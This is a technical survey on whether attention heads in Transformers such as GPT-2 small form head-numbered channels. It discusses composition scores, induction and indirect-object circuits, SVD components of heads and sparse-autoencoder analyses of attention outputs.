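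The link between the two heads is K-composition, since the induction head's key weights read directions that the previous-token head writes.

*Induction heads—illustrated* also describes a version that uses Q-composition. In this version, an early head at the second "Mira" finds the first "Mira" and copies its position, and the later head looks for the token right after that position. This version seems to form less easily, because the heads have to move positions between tokens and do arithmetic on those positions.

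Elhage and colleagues found the K-composition version in a two-layer model with no feed-forward networks. Their original diagram showed the induction heads drawing on a single first-layer head, the previous-token head, and almost no other composition. They later discovered that their code multiplied the matrices in the wrong order before taking the norm. The corrected diagram keeps that link but shows more composition elsewhere. Two of the induction heads also use a head that attends to the last several tokens, so even the simplest known circuit is less isolated than it first seemed.

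The index numbers of connected heads follow no obvious pattern. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) followed a two-layer model through training. Heads 2 and 5 of its first layer became previous-token heads, and heads 7 and 8 of its second became induction heads. In GPT-2 small, Wang ranks L4H11 (head 11 of layer 4, counting both from 0) as the strongest K-composition writer into all five induction heads, including L5H5 in the next layer. Yamagiwa and colleagues also find strong links to induction heads from L4H11 and from another previous-token head, L5H6.

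If information flowed strictly within channels, L4H11 could feed only other heads numbered 11, so this circuit is a counterexample in GPT-2 small. But one well-studied circuit is a tiny and unrepresentative sample of the 9,504 pairs of heads, so it doesn't rule out a weaker tendency for heads with the same number to connect.

The circuit also appears when researchers trace a head's inputs on actual prompts. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) ranked the earlier heads that contribute to a given head in GPT-2 small. In traces that started from an induction head, a previous-token head appeared 98% of the time, at a median rank of 4. The ranking groups heads by role, so it doesn't identify them by number.

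### Groups of connected heads

Wang also looked for larger groups of heads. Many pairs exceed the random baseline, so he kept only those whose scores were exceptional among pairs the same number of layers apart. This left 1,051 of 28,512 possible links (9,504 pairs times three kinds of composition). The median link spans five layers, and a standard clustering method divides the connected heads into five communities, each spanning at least eight of the twelve layers.

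One community has 30 heads, including all five induction heads. When Wang froze each of these 30 heads at its average output, the model lost 94.7% of its ability to predict the second half of a repeated random sequence. Freezing random sets of 30 heads, with the same number in each layer as the community, reduced that ability by a median of 1.9%. The five induction heads alone accounted for 60.8%.

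If the model had lanes that followed head order, we would expect twelve groups, each with one head per layer. A group of 30 heads must include at least three different head numbers. Clustering may not recover lanes perfectly, but a functional group this large suggests that heads with different numbers work together extensively.

Many heads also share some of the same directions. Wang combined the weights of all heads with the embedding and output matrices to find the ten most widely shared directions in the stream, then picked the two most associated with position. Deleting these two directions at every layer of GPT-2 small removed 92.3% of the same copying ability, while deleting two random directions removed 0.2%. It also raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.6 nats (the natural-log unit of prediction error), compared with 0.1 for the random pair. The position-related pair looks more like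 a channel shared by many heads than a set of separate channels between particular heads.

### A direct test of head order

A direct test, which nobody appears to have published for a standard Transformer, would measure both where heads write and which heads they feed.

One way to measure where heads write is to divide the output projection W_O of one layer of GPT-2 small into a 12-by-12 grid of 64-by-64 blocks. Each block's rows belong to one head, and its columns belong to one 64-dimension slice of the residual stream. The measure is the sum of the squared entries in the twelve diagonal blocks, divided by the sum of the squared entries in the whole matrix.

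Perfect lanes would give a diagonal share of 100%. In the worked example with two heads, the identity matrix gives 100% and the mixing matrix gives 50%. With twelve heads and no relation between head order and block order, the expected share is 1/12, or 8.3%. This baseline holds even if some heads or coordinates have much larger weights than others, because each block falls on the diagonal in exactly one-twelfth of the possible head orders.

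For independent random weights drawn from one normal distribution, the share would vary by only about 0.05 percentage points, so even 9% would stand out. Trained weights are less uniform, so a better comparison is to shuffle the heads many times and count how often the share is at least as high as the original. The same calculation for the query, key and value matrices would show whether heads also read from their own blocks.

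A low share would rule out only lanes in head order. To look for lanes in another order, one could find the assignment of heads to blocks that gives the largest share, then repeat the search after shuffling the 768 coordinates. The second search is needed for comparison because the best of so many assignments will exceed 8.3% even in a matrix without blocks. The coordinates of a lane also need not be adjacent, so a still looser test would measure, for each coordinate, how much of its squared weight comes from the head that writes to it most.

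One way to measure which heads feed which is to average the composition scores of same-numbered heads in different layers. GPT-2 small has 66 pairs of layers with 12 such pairs of heads in each, or 792 in total. The average is then recomputed several thousand times, each time after shuffling the head numbers separately within every layer. Each shuffle is an equally valid numbering of the same model's heads, by a symmetry that *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) also derives. Because scores vary with depth, shuffling within layers also keeps differences between layers from distorting the result.

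Most of the work for this second measurement has been done. Wang, and separately Yamagiwa and colleagues, scored all the relevant pairs in GPT-2 small and released their code, but neither appears to have sorted the scores by head number. If head order is irrelevant, about 88 of Wang's 1,051 exceptional links should join heads with the same number. A count of 300 would be strong evidence that head number matters, whereas 90 would be consistent with chance. If the count were high, the next step would be to find which directions those heads share.

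Pairs of heads that score highly would still need further analysis. *Talking Heads* (2024), for example, breaks a head's matrix into separate directions to find the ones that carry a known signal.

### How many directions pass through the model

Another way to look for channels is to disturb the stream early in the model and measure what changes at the end. For small disturbances, the change is described by the Jacobian, which in GPT-2 small is a 768 by 768 matrix. Each entry gives the change in one final coordinate per unit of change in one initial coordinate. The singular values show how much the model amplifies or shrinks disturbances in different directions.

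An informal measurement on GPT-2 small covered two such matrices near the end of a 1,024-token text. One related a token's final vector to its own initial vector, and the other related the vectors of tokens two places apart. In both, many singular values were close to zero but many others were not far below the largest, so the model transmitted many directions well, but not all. Two matrices from one text are a small sample, and the pattern could differ elsewhere.

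By contrast, the covariance of the stream, which measures how its coordinates vary together, shows that a few directions account for much of the variation. This can be interpreted to mean that the model has few channels, if strongly correlated signals count as one signal, or that it has many open channels whose contents point in similar directions on average. The Jacobian fits the second interpretation somewhat better, because it measures which signals can pass through the stream rather than which usually do.

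Neither measurement can detect fixed blocks, because singular values don't show which coordinates affect which. An identity matrix keeps all blocks separate and a rotation can mix them thoroughly, yet all the singular values of both are 1. Someone with the full Jacobian could check it for blocks, as with W_O, by measuring how much of its squared weight lies in the diagonal blocks.

### Heads that erase earlier output

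Separate channels would also need their contents to last long enough for later layers to use them. Elhage and colleagues suspected that some attention heads and feed-forward neurons cancel what is already in the stream. A small four-layer language model, gelu-4l, provides a clear example. The test measured how much of the output of L0H2 (head 2 of layer 0) remained in the stream at each depth, using 300 texts from the training data.

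After both layer 0 and layer 1, the stream contained almost exactly the amount that L0H2 had written. The attention heads of layer 2 then reduced this amount to nearly zero. Six of them, heads 2 to 7, wrote in the opposite direction and together cancelled a median of about 90% of L0H2's output.

To check the cause, the experimenters subtracted L0H2's output from the value inputs of the layer 2 heads, while the rest of the model still received it. Most of the cancelling stopped, so the six heads were responding to L0H2's output rather than writing a fixed vector that happened to oppose it.

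This is V-composition from one head to six, and five of the six have a different head number from the head whose output they erase. The erasure frees a direction that later layers could reuse, but the experiment did not test whether they do. If they do, the same direction could carry unrelated signals at different depths, and a researcher who found activity along it in layers 1 and 3 could easily mistake two signals for one.

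### Do heads keep their tasks across layers?

*Attention Flows for General Transformers* (Metzger, Siber and colleagues, 2022) suggests that heads with the same number in different layers tend to have related tasks. The paper states that the output projection gives each head access to the results of all earlier heads, so its task can be independent of tasks in previous layers, but that in practice heads are "biased towards keeping their respective tasks".

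The method treats attention as a network of pipes. Each token has one node per layer, and the attention from one token to another sets the capacity of the pipe between them. The method then finds the largest flow that can pass from an input token to the output. Normally the capacities are averages over all heads. For a single head, the method uses only the head with the same number in every layer, so head 3 of layer 1 connects to head 3 of layer 2. The remark is therefore, at least implicitly, about head numbers.

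The evidence consists of examples. In a model with four heads that solves problems in temporal logic, the flows for two head numbers focus on different parts of a formula and different time steps. In a translation of "The pilot lost her suitcase" into German, the flow for one head number follows "pilot lost her" and the flow for another follows "pilot" and "suitcase". Metzger and colleagues did not measure what a head does in each layer separately or compare these flows with flows through heads with different numbers.

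Without that comparison, a clear pattern is weak evidence that a task persists. If the heads in three of four layers attended mainly to their own token, the total flow would reproduce the pattern of the fourth. The logic model would be easy to test properly because its encoder has four layers with four heads each. There are 4⁴ = 256 ways to choose one head per layer, and only four of these use the same head number in every layer. If heads keep their tasks by number, those four chains should show more consistent attention than most of the other 252.

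Research on reusing attention between layers comes closer to that comparison. *Leveraging redundancy in attention with Reuse Transformers* (2021) assumes that heads in different layers have "no natural alignment", so it compares each head with its closest match in the other layer. In a 24-layer BERT model, the best-matching heads in neighbouring layers had a similarity of about 0.8.

*Cross-layer Attention Sharing for Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2024) likewise found very similar attention in adjacent layers of large language models, and reports that matching each head with its most similar counterpart "recovers the similarity". This implies that comparing heads in their stored order hides much of the similarity. *Path-Conditioned Attention Mobility* (2026) notes that sharing attention weights directly between adjacent layers works poorly in practice unless the heads are aligned first.

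Metzger and colleagues may therefore be right that tasks persist, but the head that continues a task in the next layer often seems to have a different number. Even if heads with the same number did the same task in every layer, the model would not necessarily have channel-wise flow, because two heads can attend to the same tokens while reading from and writing to entirely different directions of the stream. *Cross-layer Attention Sharing for Pre-trained Large Language Models* found that only the attention weights were similar across layers, while each layer's representations were distinct.

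## A three-dimensional signal between heads in GPT-2

Finding a channel between two heads means finding the directions of the stream that they share. In *Talking Heads* (2024), Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick did this for a few heads of GPT-2 small. They found single directions that carry a signal from one head to another, and by moving along three of them they could choose which word in a list a later head attended to. This is probably the clearest example of a localised channel in a standard Transformer.

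### The task and the heads involved

The heads belong to a circuit that Kevin Wang and colleagues described in 2022. It completes sentences such as "When Anna and Peter reached the station, Peter handed a ticket to". The right answer is "Anna", the indirect object, so the model has to avoid repeating "Peter". Three kinds of head matter here:

1. At the second "Peter", a duplicate-token head (L3H0) attends to the first "Peter" and writes into the stream that this name is a repeat.
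2. At the final "to", inhibition heads attend to the second "Peter" and write a signal based on what they find there. GPT-2 small has four of these heads: L7H3, L7H9, L8H6 and L8H10.
3. Also at "to", a mover head (L9H9) attends to a name and copies it to the output. The inhibition signal changes its query so that it attends less to "Peter" and copies "Anna".

The duplicate-token head influences the inhibition heads through V-composition, and the inhibition heads influence the mover head through Q-composition. The inhibition head L7H9 and the mover head L9H9 happen to have the same head number. With two inhibition heads in each of two layers, random numbering would produce at least one match with the mover head about 31% of the time.

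### Splitting a head into single directions

The standard composition score compares whole matrices. Pairs of heads known to interact did not reliably score higher on it than random pairs, so Merullo and colleagues split each head's matrix using singular value decomposition (SVD).

An SVD expresses a matrix as a sum of simple parts. Each part measures how much of the input lies along one direction, multiplies that number by a fixed strength (the singular value) and writes the result along one output direction. The input directions are all perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions. A small example with two parts is

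W = 3 · (0.6, 0.8)(1, 0)ᵀ + 1 · (−0.8, 0.6)(0, 1)ᵀ

For the input (2, 5), the first part reads the 2 and writes 6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.6, 4.8). The second part reads the 5 and writes 5 × (−0.8, 0.6) = (−4, 3). The output is the sum, (−0.4, 7.8). A later head that reads only along (0.6, 0.8) gets 6, all of it from the first part.

Each part is a rank-one matrix, so all its outputs lie on a single line. An OV matrix in GPT-2 small is a 768-by-768 matrix but has only 64 such parts, because the head passes everything through 64 numbers. Merullo and colleagues call the parts components and number them from 0, starting with the strongest.

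A rough calculation shows why splitting a head's matrix into components makes a shared direction easier to detect. Suppose an earlier head writes along 64 directions and a later head reads along 64, all with equal strength. They share one direction, and the others overlap only by chance. The composition score for the whole matrices is then about 0.039, barely above the 0.036 expected for unrelated heads. If we score the earlier head's components separately, the shared one scores 0.125 and the rest stay near 0.036.

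The actual scores show a similar pattern. When paired with L9H9, component 2 of L8H6 scored five standard deviations above the average for that head's components. The other inhibition heads also had one or two components that dominated their connection to L9H9. L3H0 fed the inhibition heads mainly through its components 1 and 2.

The method found no such outliers for K-composition, including in the link from L4H11 to L5H5, which is part of the induction circuit. That link may use many directions at once, or directions that the SVD does not separate. So even within GPT-2 small, we can't assume that every pair of connected heads has a one- or two-dimensional channel.

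Merullo and colleagues also started with heads whose connections were already known, which is easier than searching blind. When they searched all earlier heads for components that match L9H9, component 0 of L8H3 scored highest, though nobody had linked that head to copying. L8H3 appears to attend to words that fit the current context. After a verb such as "reading", it gave about 35% of its attention to an earlier noun that suited the verb, compared with about 5% for an unsuitable one. But adding a large multiple of the component's output direction to the stream raised L9H9's attention to the same word only from 9% to 12% on average, and the effect varied a lot between examples. A high score is therefore a good reason to run an experiment, but it doesn't prove that the model relies on the connection.

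### Removing and replacing the signal

To test whether the model uses the inhibition components, Merullo and colleagues measured an inhibition score, which is L9H9's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the first mention of the repeated name. A score of 1 means all the head's attention goes to the correct name. The unmodified model scores about 0.7.

They first deleted one component at a time by setting its singular value to zero. Deleting the component with the highest composition score generally lowered the inhibition score by 7–14%, although deleting the one in L7H3 had little effect. The reductions are modest, presumably because the other inhibition heads still supply the signal. In a stricter test, they kept only the best-matching component in each inhibition head and deleted the other 63. The inhibition score was still about 0.3, compared with 0.04 when they kept only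 component 0, the strongest one in each head.

They then replaced a head's entire output with a multiple of one component's output direction, so the head's own attention had no influence. The test used 200 prompts, half with the correct name first and half with the repeated name first. Along the direction from L8H10, large negative multiples made L9H9 avoid whichever name came first, and large positive multiples whichever came second. The signal therefore encodes a position, not a particular name. Components from unrelated heads did not have this effect.

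Editing the duplicate-token signal had a similar effect. Adding a vector along L3H0's two directions to the residual stream at one of the names, just before the inhibition heads, shifted which name L9H9 avoided.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda had warned that experiments like these can mislead, because changing the activity along a direction can alter the output through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. To address this, Merullo and colleagues copied the activity in the inhibition channel from one prompt to another that was almost identical. This removed 97.5% of the model's average preference for one name over the other and reversed its choice in 35% of cases. The corresponding figures were 111.5% and 45.1% for a direction that Makelov and colleagues had optimised for the task, and −8% and 0% for their baseline. The channel found from the weights therefore had most of the effect of the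 optimised direction, so the earlier effects are unlikely to have been mostly artificial.

### Selecting items from a list

One direction is enough to tell the first of two names from the second. To test whether the same heads could track longer lists, Merullo and colleagues devised a "laundry list" task. A prompt names several objects to buy, then repeats all but one in a different order, and the model has to supply the missing one. They made 250 prompts for each list length from 3 to 20 objects.

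GPT-2 small gets worse at this as the list grows, and it tends to choose the last object whether or not it is correct. The inhibition heads are also active on these prompts and attend to the objects that have already been repeated.

Changing a single component could not direct L9H9 to every object, since the head attended to the first or the last and rarely to those in between. The experimenters then varied three components together, using each as one axis of a three-dimensional space. They tried all 9,261 combinations of values from −100 to 100 in steps of 10 and recorded which object L9H9 attended to most in each.

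In the resulting map, the first and last objects each had their own region, and each additional object took up a new wedge between them. With about 9 or 10 objects, the wedges became small and started to break up.

The signal has three dimensions partly because the experimenters left out L7H3, which had the weakest effect, to make the results easier to plot. The paper lists the axes as component 6 of L7H9, component 2 of L8H6 and component 10 of L8H6, but elsewhere it uses the last of these as a control with no inhibition effect. The third axis should probably be component 1 of L8H10.

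Setting the three components to the region for the correct object raised accuracy from 64% to 86% for lists of three objects. For eight objects, accuracy reached about 51%, roughly the same as the unmodified model's with four. The experimenters used the position of the right answer to choose the region, so these results don't fairly measure how well the model could do by itself. They do show that L9H9 responds to the signal and that the model often sets the signal wrongly.

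Merullo and colleagues conclude that the channel runs out of capacity as lists grow. The fragmented wedges support this, and so does the drop in accuracy on longer lists even when the model receives the right setting. But longer lists also make it harder to work out which object is missing, and the experiments don't fully separate the two causes. Larger models such as GPT-2 XL, OPT-6.7B and Pythia-6.9B also get worse with longer lists, though more slowly, but nobody showed that the same channel is the cause.

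### The same mechanism in Pythia

Merullo and colleagues repeated part of the analysis on Pythia-160M, an open language model about the size of GPT-2 small. They found one inhibition head, L6H6, that feeds a mover head, L9H5. As in GPT-2, a single component (component 2) carried most of the signal. An induction head, L4H11, had a strong V-composition score with this component, so the signal probably passes from L4H11 to L6H6 to L9H5.

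Pythia's developers published copies of the model saved during training, making it possible to see when the signal appears. The experimenters compared pairs of prompts that differ only in the order of the names, and counted how often the two prompts fell on opposite sides of the component's direction. Adding component 2 of L6H6 from the finished model to the same head in earlier copies strengthened the inhibition, and subtracting it weakened the inhibition. The direction therefore had some of its later function before training ended.

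The evidence from Pythia is weaker. Pythia encodes word order by rotating queries and keys by an amount that depends on position, so a head has no single QK matrix that the composition score can use. Only interventions therefore support the link from L6H6 to L9H5, while in GPT-2 the weights also provide independent evidence.

### Why this is not a block of coordinates

The channel is a subspace that several heads share. Merullo and colleagues do not report testing whether its directions align with particular coordinates or with the order of heads. Their method would not favour such an alignment, because rotating the whole residual stream changes neither singular values nor composition scores.

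One could apply the block test for W_O to these single directions. For a random direction, the share of squared length in any one block averages 8.3%, with a standard deviation of about 1.4 percentage points. If component 2 of L8H6 had 90% of its squared length in the seventh block, that would be strong evidence that the head writes to its own lane.

L8H6 and L8H10 both affect L9H9's query, so even without this measurement, the circuit is a second counterexample to strict lanes in GPT-2 small, along with the induction circuit.

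The signal resembles channel-wise flow in one respect, because the information stays in a small part of the stream for several layers. L7H9 can still read what L3H0 wrote after the three layers in between. But the same signal does not continue to layer 9 in the same directions. The inhibition heads read that a name is a repeat, then use their own output directions to write a new signal about which position to avoid.

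### Tracing signals from the head that reads them

Other researchers have since found low-dimensional signals with different methods, although the directions depend on the prompt more than the example above suggests. None of them appears to have tested whether the signals follow head order.

Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, developed a related method before they knew of *Talking Heads*. They decompose the QK matrix of the head that receives a signal. Suppose x is the stream vector of the token that is attending and y is the vector of the token it attends to. The attention score is then a sum of 64 terms:

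score = Σ σₖ (xᵀuₖ)(vₖᵀy)

Here uₖ and vₖ are the k-th pair of singular directions and σₖ is their strength. A term is large only if x has a large component along uₖ and y has one along vₖ.

To separate signal from noise, Franco and Crovella set aside the largest group of terms that adds up to zero or less. Usually 20 or fewer terms remained, and often only two or three. Some of this sparsity comes from the rule itself, which discards as many terms as will cancel one another. But the heads also differed in ways that fit their functions. L4H11, which attends to the previous token, mostly used one term. L8H6 consistently used about six. L3H0, which has to compare whole tokens to find duplicates, used a broad range.

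The filter made a signal's source much easier to find. When Franco and Crovella measured contributions along all 64 directions, many earlier heads seemed to influence L9H9 and another mover head, L10H0. When they kept only the relevant directions, L8H6 stood out as a source for both. One head can thus supply two later heads with different numbers, so the channel is not private to a single pair.

Subtracting individual signals from the stream made GPT-2 worse at naming the indirect object in almost every case tested, and adding the signals a second time made it better. The changes were tiny compared with the stream, since the cosine similarity between the vectors before and after was generally above 0.999.

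Franco and Crovella's main criticism of *Talking Heads* is that composition scores depend only on the weights, whereas the directions a head uses also depend on the input. In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (2025), they made the search for those directions precise. Given a head that attends from one token to another, the task is to find a small set of earlier components and a small subspace such that the head would not have attended there if those components had not written to that subspace. Their poster, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, reports that the subspaces are consistently small in GPT-2 and Gemma-2 2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters. It also describes control signals that make heads attend to the first token when they have nothing useful to copy. They report "a surprising degree of global coordination across attention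 heads", which is hard to reconcile with channels that serve one head each.

In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) narrow the signals further with a newer version of the method. They treat each combination of an earlier component and a single direction as a separate candidate, estimate how much each candidate contributes to the attention weight, and remove the largest contributors until the weight falls below a threshold. Most of the signals they found in three tasks used only one direction.

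The table gives the average number of connections in a circuit for the indirect-object task and the share of signals whose automatically written description explained them better than chance.

| Model | Connections, 2025 method | Connections, 2026 method | Signals with a useful description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 639 | 154 | 63% |
| Pythia-160M | 354 | 147 | 50% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 7,086 | 215 | 31% |

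The useful share is lowest in the largest model, but three models are too few to establish a trend, and they also differ in design and training data. Another language model wrote and judged the descriptions, which Franco and colleagues call suggestive, not conclusive.

Their results also complicate the account of L9H9. In GPT-2 small, the circuits for individual prompts fell into two groups according to which name came first. L9H9 appeared in both, but the combined signals reaching its query pointed in partly opposite directions in the two groups, with a negative cosine similarity. Franco and colleagues interpret this as evidence of two mechanisms. When the correct name comes second, several heads mark it as the second item of a pair. When it comes first, the model relies on more general cues about repeated structure. The negative similarity is also roughly what we would expect from the earlier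 experiments, in which reversing the direction of a signal changed which name L9H9 avoided.

The two accounts may describe much the same signal. But Franco and colleagues found similar differences in mGPT, a multilingual model. The model used many of the same heads but partly different signals for prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. Even a reliable connection between two heads may therefore use different directions for different inputs.

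### Why singular directions might carry meaning

These methods assume that the directions an SVD produces correspond to something the model represents. They may not, because singular directions are perpendicular by construction, while a model's features (the properties it represents as directions in the stream) need not be.

Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, tested the assumption in a small model that stored 20 features in 10 dimensions, where they could observe the features directly. They trained one attention head to attend whenever the first token contained one chosen feature and the second contained another. After training, the head's QK matrix had one large singular value, and the two directions associated with that value matched the two features. Those features had also become perpendicular to all the others, which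 reduced interference.

They also prove that, in a simplified version of this setting with one pair of features, the match is exact if the features are spread evenly through the space. If they are not, the singular directions tilt away from the features. This supports using an SVD to look for candidates, but confirming them still requires interventions. The argument is about QK matrices, so it applies more directly to the methods of Franco and his colleagues than to the OV components in *Talking Heads*.

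### Larger models

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, used singular directions to analyze ten models with up to 32 billion parameters. They describe each head as a channel that moves information from one token to another when both tokens match the head's main singular directions. Words with more specific meanings, such as famous names, tended to project more strongly onto the directions that control what a head copies. These results suggest that singular directions remain informative in models far larger than GPT-2. However, they use "channel" to mean the head itself, which is a different claim from finding a channel between an earlier head and a later one.

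In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to break a stream vector into a sum of a few features from a large learned list. An attention score then becomes a sum over pairs of features, one from each token, plus bias and error terms. This method doesn't use SVD, so it is a fairly independent way to look for the same kind of signal.

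In one example, the model had to complete a second mention of "Aunt Sally". Earlier heads had marked "Sally" as the name of an aunt, and later heads used this mark in their keys to find the name again. When Kamath and colleagues removed the mark from the keys of selected heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted other names for aunts. This is K-composition through an identifiable feature. *Talking Heads* found no dominant component for K-composition in GPT-2.

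However, the signal was less concentrated than in GPT-2. The experimenters had to change roughly 3–10% of the model's heads to get the effect. They needed fewer than half as many when they froze the attention of all the other heads, which suggests that later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending to the name.

Several signals can also act at once. When the name was "Aunt Mary Sue", some heads matched "Mary" with a feature for the token after "Mary" and separately matched two features for the name of an aunt or uncle. The two matches contributed independently, so the interaction needed at least two dimensions, and Kamath and colleagues also saw several weaker ones.

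## Whether a feature stays inside one head's output

Most of the signals described so far are directions in the residual stream. Before the output projection, the heads' outputs are still separate, so we can ask whether a recognisable piece of content, such as "this sentence is a question", sits in one head's output or is spread over several. If most content were spread over several heads, giving each head a separate channel would split that content up.

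### Autoencoders on the concatenated outputs

A single number in a head slice rarely has a clear meaning, so researchers look for features, which here are directions in the whole concatenated row. They usually do this with a sparse autoencoder, as Kamath and colleagues did on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained one autoencoder for each layer of GPT-2 small. Most of these autoencoders have 24,576 features to describe a row of 768 numbers. They work in two steps:

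1. The encoder computes an activation for each feature. It takes the dot product of the row with a learned vector, adds a constant and replaces negative results with zero.
2. The decoder multiplies each activation by a second learned vector of 768 numbers, called the feature's decoder vector, and adds up the results to reconstruct the row.

Training reduces both the reconstruction error and a penalty on the activations, so only a few features are active at once. In GPT-2 small, an average of 3 to 21 features were active per token, depending on the layer.

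Setting a layer's attention output to zero makes the model's predictions worse. Replacing the output with its reconstruction instead avoided 76% to 99% of that damage. Kissane and colleagues also inspected 30 random features per layer and found a clear explanation for about 80% of them, though these judgements are subjective and the samples are small.

They trained an autoencoder on the whole row, so a feature can lie within one head's output or span several. Training a separate autoencoder on each head would have ruled out features that several heads write together.

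### Measuring each head's share

A decoder vector has the same layout as the concatenated row, so it divides into one piece of 64 numbers per head. Kissane and colleagues use the length of each piece to estimate how strongly each head writes the feature:

share of head k = ‖d_k‖ / (‖d_1‖ + ‖d_2‖ + ... + ‖d_H‖)

where d_k is the piece of the decoder vector that belongs to head k. The following numbers are invented, for a layer with three heads and two numbers per slice:

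| Feature | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Lengths | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 4) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | 5, 1, 0 | 83%, 17%, 0% |
| B | (3, 4) | (4, 3) | (0, 5) | 5, 5, 5 | 33%, 33%, 33% |

Feature A comes almost entirely from head 1, while feature B comes equally from all three heads. (Real decoder vectors have a total length of 1, but rescaling doesn't change the shares.)

The formula adds up lengths, not squared lengths, which makes features look more spread out than they are. Suppose a feature in GPT-2 small has 81% of its squared length in one head and the rest divided evenly among the other eleven. The formula gives that head a share of only 38%, because the lengths in the other eleven add up to more than the length in that one. A share of 60% or more therefore indicates a very concentrated feature.

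The shares are calculated from weights alone, so they don't show what happens on a particular text. To measure this, Kissane and colleagues split the encoder's dot product into one term per head. Each term is that head's contribution to the feature's activation on a given token, before the step that removes negative values.

### Concentrated and spread features

In a small two-layer language model that Kissane and colleagues studied, some features come mostly from one head and others come from several. One feature predicts the token "board" when the current token was followed by "board" earlier in the text. An induction head, L1H6, accounted for 94% of the variation in this feature's activation over 10 million tokens. Another feature is active in questions that begin with "Which", and three heads each accounted for more than 10% of its variation.

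L1H6 had a share of at least 60% in 586 features, about 5% of all features that were ever active, so concentrated features are not rare in this model. Of these, 450 behaved like induction features in an automatic test, compared with 3 of 500 features in which L1H6 had a share below 10%. Features with a high L1H6 share therefore tend to match what the head is known to do. This count covers only one head in one layer, so it doesn't give the proportion of all features that are concentrated in a single head.

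In GPT-2 small, Kissane and colleagues found that features that continue a numbered list depend heavily on L9H1, and features that suppress a repeated word depend mostly on L10H7. Features that predict a name from the context draw mainly on two heads, L9H9 and L9H6. L9H9, the mover head from the indirect-object circuit, is one of the best-understood heads in the model, and it appears to share some of its output features with L9H6.

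Heads that contribute to the same feature may still do slightly different things. GPT-2 small has two induction heads in layer 5, L5H1 and L5H5, and a single "induction" feature covering both would hide a difference between them. Kissane and colleagues looked at the features with the largest share in each head and suspected that L5H1 needs a longer match. They tested this without the autoencoder, using random repeated tokens. With one matching token, L5H5 already gave about 70% of its attention to the token that should come next, while L5H1 gave less than 30%. With two or more, L5H1 gave over 70%.

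### Heads with several roles

For each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, Kissane and colleagues also took the ten features in which that head had the largest share and checked whether the features were related. All ten were related for only 14 heads. They conclude that at least 90% of the heads are "polysemantic", meaning that they have several unrelated roles.

They confirmed one case without the autoencoder. The features of L10H2 suggested that it copies digits, as in "Image 2/8 ... Image 5/8", and also helps to complete web addresses. They made test texts for each task and removed the heads of layer 10 one at a time. Removing L10H2 hurt performance the most on both tasks.

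The 90% figure is less certain than this example. Kissane and colleagues treat it as a lower bound, because a head whose top ten features are related may have other roles further down the list. But the figure depends on how broadly one defines a role. It includes eight heads in which all but one or two of the top ten features fit a single role, and without those heads it would be 85%. It also includes L5H10, whose features all track the topic of a text but each concern different topics, and one could reasonably call that a single role.

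The same difficulty arises in larger models. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic describe a tool for examining heads across a wide range of texts, and apply it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Previous work had linked one early head to measuring the width of a line of text. *HeadVis* reports that this head also connects the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776", and the pieces of long words. The head's queries, keys and outputs for these three behaviours formed separate clusters. Another head first seemed to specialise in multiple-choice answers, but the researchers now think it has one broader role, finding content that the model is about to repeat.

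The fact that a head has several roles is not evidence that features are spread over several heads. Luger and colleagues point out that a head can write unrelated content along different directions, so later layers can tell its roles apart by reading from that head alone. A unit in a feed-forward network can't do this, because it always writes along the same direction. All 144 heads of GPT-2 small could therefore have several roles while every feature stayed inside one head's output. A model with fixed blocks could work that way too, with several kinds of content in each head's block.

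### Forcing each feature into one head

A more direct test for spread is to prohibit it and see what is lost. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Progress on Attention*, a 2025 update whose results they describe as preliminary.

They used a multitoken transcoder, a network that imitates a whole attention layer. Its features first activate on the tokens that information comes from. The network then moves each feature's activations to other tokens, using a weighted mixture of the attention patterns of the layer's real heads. The weights, called the head loading vector, show which heads the feature relies on. A decoder then writes the result at the destination tokens.

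Jermyn and colleagues trained transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer language model. Induction features relied mostly on known induction heads, and many had nearly identical loadings across heads. They also trained a version in which each feature could use only one head. This version needed roughly two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and its features more often connected tokens that seemed unrelated. They consider these results moderate evidence for "attention superposition", the hypothesis that models spread features over several heads.

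Jermyn and colleagues also looked for features spread over different layers. They trained one autoencoder on the value vectors of all heads in layers 4 and 10 together, and compared it with two separate autoencoders, one for each layer. The joint autoencoder needed about half as many active features for the same error. They see this as significant evidence that attention features span layers. But a simpler explanation for at least part of the reduction is that heads in the two layers may read the same content from the same token, because it is still in the stream.

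One could use this joint autoencoder to test channel-wise flow with features instead of whole heads. For every feature, one would compute each head's share in both layers, then check whether features with a large share in the third head of layer 4 also tend to have a large share in the third head of layer 10. Shuffling the head numbers would again give the level expected by chance. Jermyn and colleagues computed the shares, but used them to study how many dimensions a behaviour needs, not to compare head numbers.

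### How many dimensions attention outputs fill

If several heads write the same content to the residual stream, their outputs should overlap, and the attention layer's combined output should fill fewer dimensions than the heads could fill separately. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured how many dimensions it fills.

Their measure is the effective rank. They collect a layer's outputs for 10 million tokens, subtract the mean and compute the singular values, which here show how much the outputs vary along different directions. They then divide the singular values by their sum to get fractions p₁, p₂ and so on:

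effective rank = exp(−Σ p_k ln p_k)

Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4. Values of 7, 1, 1 and 1 give about 2.6, because most of the variation is along one direction.
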